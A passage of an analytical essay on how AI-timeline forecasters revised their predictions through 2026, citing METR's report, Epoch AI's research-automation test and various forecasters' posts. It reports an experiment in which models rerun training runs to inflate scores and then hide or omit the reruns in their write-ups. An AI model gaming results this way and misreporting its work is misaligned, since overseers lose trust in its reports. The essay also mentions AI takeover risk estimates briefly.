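| Extrapolate self-reported labor uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
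| Extrapolate how much uplift each ECI point adds | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

In the research-taste row, the later date allows for uncertainty in the parameters. In the ECI row, the July date is based on the assumption that AI provided no meaningful help a year ago, and the December date is based on taking the staff's own reports at face value. Most of these methods ignore further speed-ups from automation, which would bring SAR closer. But they rely heavily on data from a single company, so their agreement could come from shared errors.

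The last row has a different problem, because fewer than one in 25 of Kokotajlo's original simulations had a speed-up that large by November. In those simulations, several parameters happened to have extreme values. If the model has the wrong structure, its most extreme simulations aren't necessarily its most accurate. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later, because the simulations that matched both figures were accelerating less sharply. The group tried to find out what had gone wrong with the model but couldn't reach a firm conclusion.

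These revisions used capability evidence differently from Cotra's in 2022. Cotra had to decide what a few impressive systems implied about an amount of computation that nobody could observe. By late 2026, forecasters could compare their model's predictions of how much AI speeds up AI research with an estimate of that speedup. Such an estimate can quickly make a model more or less accurate, since a single number from one company moved the forecasts by more than a year.

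It also narrowed the forecasters' disagreement, which the model couldn't do. In August a reader had pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts weren't converging and asked which milestones might resolve their differences. Lifland and colleagues had none to suggest and admitted that the gap was concerning. By November they all expected SAR in 2027, though their probabilities for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 still ranged from 35% to 65%.

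## Why individual forecasters revise, or do not

Most forecasters publish only an explanation of why they changed their minds, not a model. Like a medical case report, such an explanation describes one case in detail but reveals little about others. It shows which evidence the forecaster believes mattered, but can't establish that this evidence caused the change. Published explanations also leave out most people who revised quietly, or who saw the same evidence and kept their dates.

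Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt explained their revisions early in 2026, after a run of strong coding models. In November, within two weeks of METR's report that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, three others commented: Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast; Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board; and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

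| Forecaster | Milestone | Before | After | Evidence named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, February | METR's longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours | Over 100 hours | A single result and some demonstrations |
| Greenblatt, March | Full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 | About 15% | About 26% | Several model releases, demonstrations and hands-on trials |
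| Patel, November | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | At least "the better part of a decade" away | By 2030 | AI's proofs, METR's report, company data and debates |
| Christiano, November | Superintelligence within a year | – | About one in three | The current pace of development |
| Mowshowitz, November | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 | – | Somewhat under 50% | METR's report, as confirmation |

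The last two rows give current odds, so they don't measure a revision.

### A forecast that lasted a month

In January, Cotra forecast 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra's post about having underestimated AI, also published in Planned Obsolescence as *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, explains why the forecast range then looked too low.

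The higher starting point accounts for only about half of the revision. To grow from 5 hours in mid-January to 24 hours at the end of December, the time horizon would have to double every five months. At that pace, a 12-hour horizon would reach 47 hours in the remaining ten months. Cotra guessed more than 100 hours, which requires at least one extra doubling, so Cotra must also have expected faster growth.

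Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, though only four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months.

One reason to think that the horizon might soon start growing faster than exponentially was theoretical. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but they can divide a month of software work fairly easily, and a project of several years is mostly a bundle of shorter ones. If every long project could be divided this way, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could handle a project of any size, with some copies managing the others. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months.

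Cotra's probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development in 2026 was 10% in January and still 10% in February. In between, other forecasters, including some who were generally more bullish, had told Cotra that 10% seemed a bit high. After Opus 4.6, it felt about right to Cotra again. Cotra kept the same estimate but no longer saw any solid trend that ruled out full automation soon.

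By November Cotra had gone further. Anthropic had told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra had seen only the redacted version of METR's report, but read it as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, and wrote that a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year.

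### Greenblatt and the tasks that are easy to check

In late 2025 Greenblatt examined Anthropic's official prediction that "powerful AI", able to outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields, would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance at about 6%, mainly by extrapolating trends. If METR's trend held, AI at the end of 2026 would have a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people 16 hours and an 80% chance of completing tasks that take 3 hours, far short of what the prediction required. Breakthroughs big enough to break the trend seemed to come about once a decade.

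Greenblatt had more sympathy for an informal counterargument. Eighteen months earlier, AI had been close to useless as a software engineer working alone, and now it was decent, so perhaps another eighteen months would bring the remaining progress needed.

A few months later, Greenblatt gave reasons for shorter timelines that were much closer to that counterargument. AI had turned out to be surprisingly good at large programming jobs that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It can write its own tests, run them, fix whatever fails and keep going for a very long time, so a bad decision rarely ruins the result. Greenblatt had expected the 50% time horizon on such jobs to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but now estimated that it was 20 times as long.

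Greenblatt had also tried AI agents on long tasks. Redwood Research describes two software projects that would each take a person between 3 and 30 years. With occasional reminders to keep going, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each, though the code quality was poor. On an AI research task, they achieved between a few days and a little over a week of progress. They mostly made small adjustments and were bad at deciding which ideas were worth testing.

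Greenblatt limited the size of his update because most AI research requires expensive experiments or good judgment, and he thought AI's judgment was improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to work as an agent.

So the same person reasoned mainly from trends when explaining why powerful AI was unlikely to come soon, and from particular systems when explaining why it had come closer. A reader of the AI Futures Project's April update noticed that the trend didn't account for Greenblatt's whole revision. The reader calculated that at the current doubling time of about 125 days, AI would do month-long tasks at 80% reliability in February 2029, only about six months earlier than Greenblatt's 2025 forecast had implied. But Greenblatt's median for full automation had become two years earlier. Greenblatt replied that progress now seemed faster, that AI was speeding up research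 more, and that the horizon would start to accelerate sooner. So about three quarters of the revision came from expectations that a straight extrapolation doesn't include.

The revision also looks less dramatic over a longer period, because it almost exactly reversed Greenblatt's cut from 25% to 15% after GPT-5.

Some of the movement was noise, as Greenblatt admits. In the comments on the April update, Greenblatt first claimed to be between Kokotajlo and the more cautious Lifland. After checking the numbers more carefully, Greenblatt withdrew this and reported being close to Lifland on the Automated Coder (AC) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), somewhat earlier on AC and later on TED-AI. No new model had come out in between. Greenblatt had thought about it more, and remarked that these views weren't stable on reflection. Greenblatt gave a similar warning in the March post, whose forecasts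 had moved to later dates during the previous week after further thought.

Greenblatt still gives exact percentages, arguing that rounding them to the nearest 5 or 10 would make them slightly worse. That's reasonable, but readers shouldn't attach much meaning to a change of a few points.

Published medians can also mislead readers about how much time a forecaster expects between milestones. AI research "parity" is the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020. Greenblatt's medians for parity and TED-AI are about three and a half years apart, but if parity arrives before 2035, Greenblatt expects TED-AI only about 1.75 years later. Each step has a small chance of taking very long, and those chances add up and push the later median back. Early parity would also suggest that progress is fast in general.

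### November 2026

Patel named mathematics as an important influence. In 2024 AI could barely solve problems from school competitions, and by autumn 2026 it had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Patel concedes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI has been much better at settling well-defined questions than at coming up with new theories. He argues that this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand things, whereas an AI company mostly wants a method that trains a better model and can see from the results whether it has one.

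For a year and a half, Patel had argued that AI lacks basic learning abilities that people have and is therefore much less useful at work than it seems. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still holds that AI is worse than people at almost everything, and points out that a system able to solve Millennium Prize problems can't edit Patel's videos. But Patel no longer believes that AI needs those learning abilities before it can take over AI research, and now thinks that narrow skill at research could supply them later.

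One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part of AI research is turning a vague aim into a measurement that nobody can game. Patel gave examples of good measurements, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. These are sensible measures of progress, but they don't fully answer Wu, because a company also needs training tasks and data for everything else it wants AI to do. Patel replied that researchers with no outside expertise already make most improvements to data, by filtering it better and generating more of it.

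Christiano's odds were more alarming than Patel's, but he said less about how they had changed. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. He thought the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He described the change in his view in words rather than odds, from a hypothetical risk at some unspecified time to a severe one in the next 6 to 12 months.

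In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of these updates but complained that they were late. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a faster internal pace for some time, and he asked what people had expected METR to find. He thought many of them were correcting a failure to update months earlier. His own reaction to METR's central estimate was that this had "been obviously happening".

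The complaint is partly fair. Forecasters should make any revision they can foresee, so anyone who had confidently expected METR to report a doubling should already have shortened their timelines. Public evidence was also growing. OpenAI reported in September that, over the summer, the tenth of its researchers who used AI most had gone from about $1,000 of internal AI coding a day to over $7,000. But outsiders had less evidence than METR, and in August Anthropic still said that the speed-up from AI was less than twofold. A forecaster who half believed the companies could reasonably revise a lot when METR, which had access to private data, supported their claims. Distinguishing belated updates from reasonable ones would require each person's probabilities from before the report, including Mowshowitz's.

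Mowshowitz also thought some people were now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli revised in both directions within the month, first writing an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings and then growing uncomfortable with it. Apart from the dispute over computing power, Tadepalli's *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) objects that METR studied whether AI is automating AI research, not what happens afterwards. Many people with long timelines expect slow progress from SAR to TED-AI because AI will need data from fields outside AI research, and METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds about that.

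Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a similar distinction but learns more from the report. Davidson made a strong update towards AI automating its own research soon, and a moderate one towards progress then accelerating all the way to superintelligence. That acceleration depends on whether better AI does enough extra research to produce still better AI when the supply of chips stays fixed, and the report contains some evidence about this. Davidson and Tadepalli can both be right, because the feedback loop could be strong within AI research while AI still lacks data about everything else.

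### What Lifland and Erdil think benchmarks measure

Ege Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. Eli Lifland expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Much of the gap comes from how they interpret benchmark scores.

Lifland uses benchmarks and measures of uplift to judge how far AI has progressed, though he doesn't take them at face value. He previously set a high threshold for AC, 125 years, partly because benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. But he expressed that gap as extra doublings on the same scale, so every new doubling brought AC closer. Erdil doubts that the missing abilities lie on that scale at all. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, an AI-generated summary of an earlier debate, the dispute was over whether the ability to act as an agent is a much harder problem than specialised intelligence. If it is, a model can go from 50% to 90%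 on a programming benchmark with most of the progress still to be made.

That summary gives Erdil's timeline at the time as 30 to 35 years or more for AI that drives substantial economic growth. It is weak evidence that Erdil's date has since moved more than a decade earlier, because the milestones differ and the person who posted the summary hadn't listened to the podcast.

Patel (2026) brought Erdil and Kokotajlo together in late November for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil said the main disagreement was about the "software-only singularity", in which AI improves AI so efficiently that a decade of progress takes about six months with a fixed stock of chips. Erdil gave this a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

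That one probability can account for nearly the whole gap in their dates. Suppose Erdil's figure is 15%, and that a software-only singularity would bring full automation before 2030. For Erdil's overall median to be 2040, the other 85% must carry a 41% chance of full automation by then, since

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.41 ≈ 0.50

Replacing the 15% with Kokotajlo's figure, and changing nothing else, moves the median from 2040 to before 2030. A forecaster in Erdil's position can therefore update modestly on new evidence and hardly change the median, until the probability of the fast route gets close to one half and the median drops sharply.

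Despite his doubts, Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the video-game store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Results like these would bear on those doubts more directly than another programming score, because they test whether AI can cope with situations nobody prepared it for.

### A test of AI as a researcher

People with longer timelines can also point to an experiment. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether AI could carry out a whole research project, from first idea to working method. The researchers chose a recently published training technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper on it, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and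 no internet access. The models had to invent a technique of their own that beat a strong existing baseline.

On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of training time, the figure fell to 15%. The technique also seemed to borrow from older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't help.

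Both models reran almost identical training runs so that luck would eventually produce a better score, and their working notes show they knew this would inflate the results. Both also hid the reruns to some extent. Fable 5's write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A company using such models would need people to check everything, which would cancel some of the time saved.

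The paper was probably in the newer models' training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly reconstructing the human method without acknowledging it, while Fable 5.1 tried to reconstruct it and gave up. Neither matched the original. This result is in some ways more telling, because it suggests that AI struggles to carry out good ideas as well as to come up with them.

The test covers only one technique and sets a high standard. Epoch AI chose a method that had worked well enough to publish, and many human researchers given the same 3,000 hours would presumably not find anything as good. Owen and Bye stress that AI is improving fast and would have done much worse a year earlier. The results also don't contradict METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up, because AI can make researchers much faster by writing their code and running their experiments without being able to replace them. But the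 results do count against the view that replacement is only months away, and they match what Greenblatt saw in March, when agents working on a research problem kept tinkering instead of finding something new.

### Diffusion and the dates that don't move

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who work on AI and its effects on society, mostly forecast how quickly AI will change the economy, though they are sometimes counted as forecasters with very long timelines. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy without becoming anything like a separate species. The essay distinguishes inventing a technology from building products with it, and both from diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt those products and change how they work. They argue that diffusion sets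 the pace of the economic effects, and that a better model does little to make the rest of society change faster.

This explains why new models hardly change their views in either direction. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told readers who had become more sympathetic to their thesis because GPT-5 was disappointing that they might not have understood it. By their logic, the strength of a new model is not evidence about how fast AI will diffuse.

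Patel and Narayanan drew different conclusions from the same Anthropic figures. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development last August, up from under 1% in February. Patel cited this as evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research dramatically. In a note that September, Narayanan expected no sudden change even if the share approached 100%, citing software engineering as a precedent. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship software only moderately faster, still need engineers, and haven't clearly made life better for their users. AI does the tasks that people can specify, but the work between those tasks is hard to specify and remains a human bottleneck.

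Narayanan's argument doesn't rely on AI's present weaknesses, which makes it harder to refute by pointing to the next model. A study by Narayanan's own group had found that AI agents lacked creativity and judgment, but Narayanan sets this finding aside in the note because AI might soon overcome those limits.

The framework also has an explicit exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended it "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through AI that improves itself. The AI Futures Project forecasts such a discontinuity for 2027. If it happens, the framework's prediction about diffusion won't have failed, but the framework may no longer describe what comes next. The disagreement about dates therefore depends on the same feedback loop that Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about. The economic evidence so far is mixed. AI has had no large effect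 on GDP yet, but AI companies' revenue keeps beating forecasts, which is hard to reconcile with very slow adoption.

Cotra (2026) suggests in *Science and speculation* a further reason why some careful people revise late. Scientists, like courts, deliberately ignore some good evidence so that people with different starting assumptions can agree on the rest. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and scientists took perhaps another eighty years to reach a consensus. Someone who holds AI forecasts to this scientific standard will give little weight to a striking demonstration or a redacted report. They will revise more slowly than an ideal forecaster but avoid some embarrassing reversals.

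### Forecasters who move together

Five people who shorten their timelines in the same year provide fewer than five independent pieces of evidence. Patel wrote the November essay with substantial help from Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, and had earlier debated Greenblatt on his podcast. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* describes Patel as visibly taken aback several times in that debate. Cotra thanked Greenblatt for help with the modelling in the November post, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, the statistician Olle Häggström (2026) said that he was already revising his view and that Christiano's interview had added to the revision. It is sensible to defer to someone as well informed as Christiano, but counting Häggström's new view as further support for Christiano's counts the same judgment twice.

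Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, was suspicious of the anxious mood well before METR's report. Lambert thinks the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI companies amplifies every worry about AI, and that staff who were already anxious became more so once thousands of AI agents were working around them. Lambert also recalls loud warnings in 2023 and 2024 about dangers that didn't arrive when predicted. The mood could explain why people were ready to revise their forecasts, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to, since the agents were doing useful work.

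Forecasters can't easily rule out that other people's mood has influenced their revisions. Cotra said the 2022 revision of the biological-anchors forecast came mostly from thinking and talking with people, "rather than updates from events in the world". A reader at Astral Codex Ten later quoted this and asked why, in that case, the change had gone in the same direction as everyone else's mood. It's a good question, though better arguments can also spread through conversation and shift many people's forecasts in the same direction.

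Sceptics who change their minds seldom leave much of a record. One of them wrote *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, which attacked people for justifying short timelines with straight lines on graphs. In 2026 the author added a note at the top: "It looks like I was wrong!" That sentence doesn't give a new date or the evidence for one.
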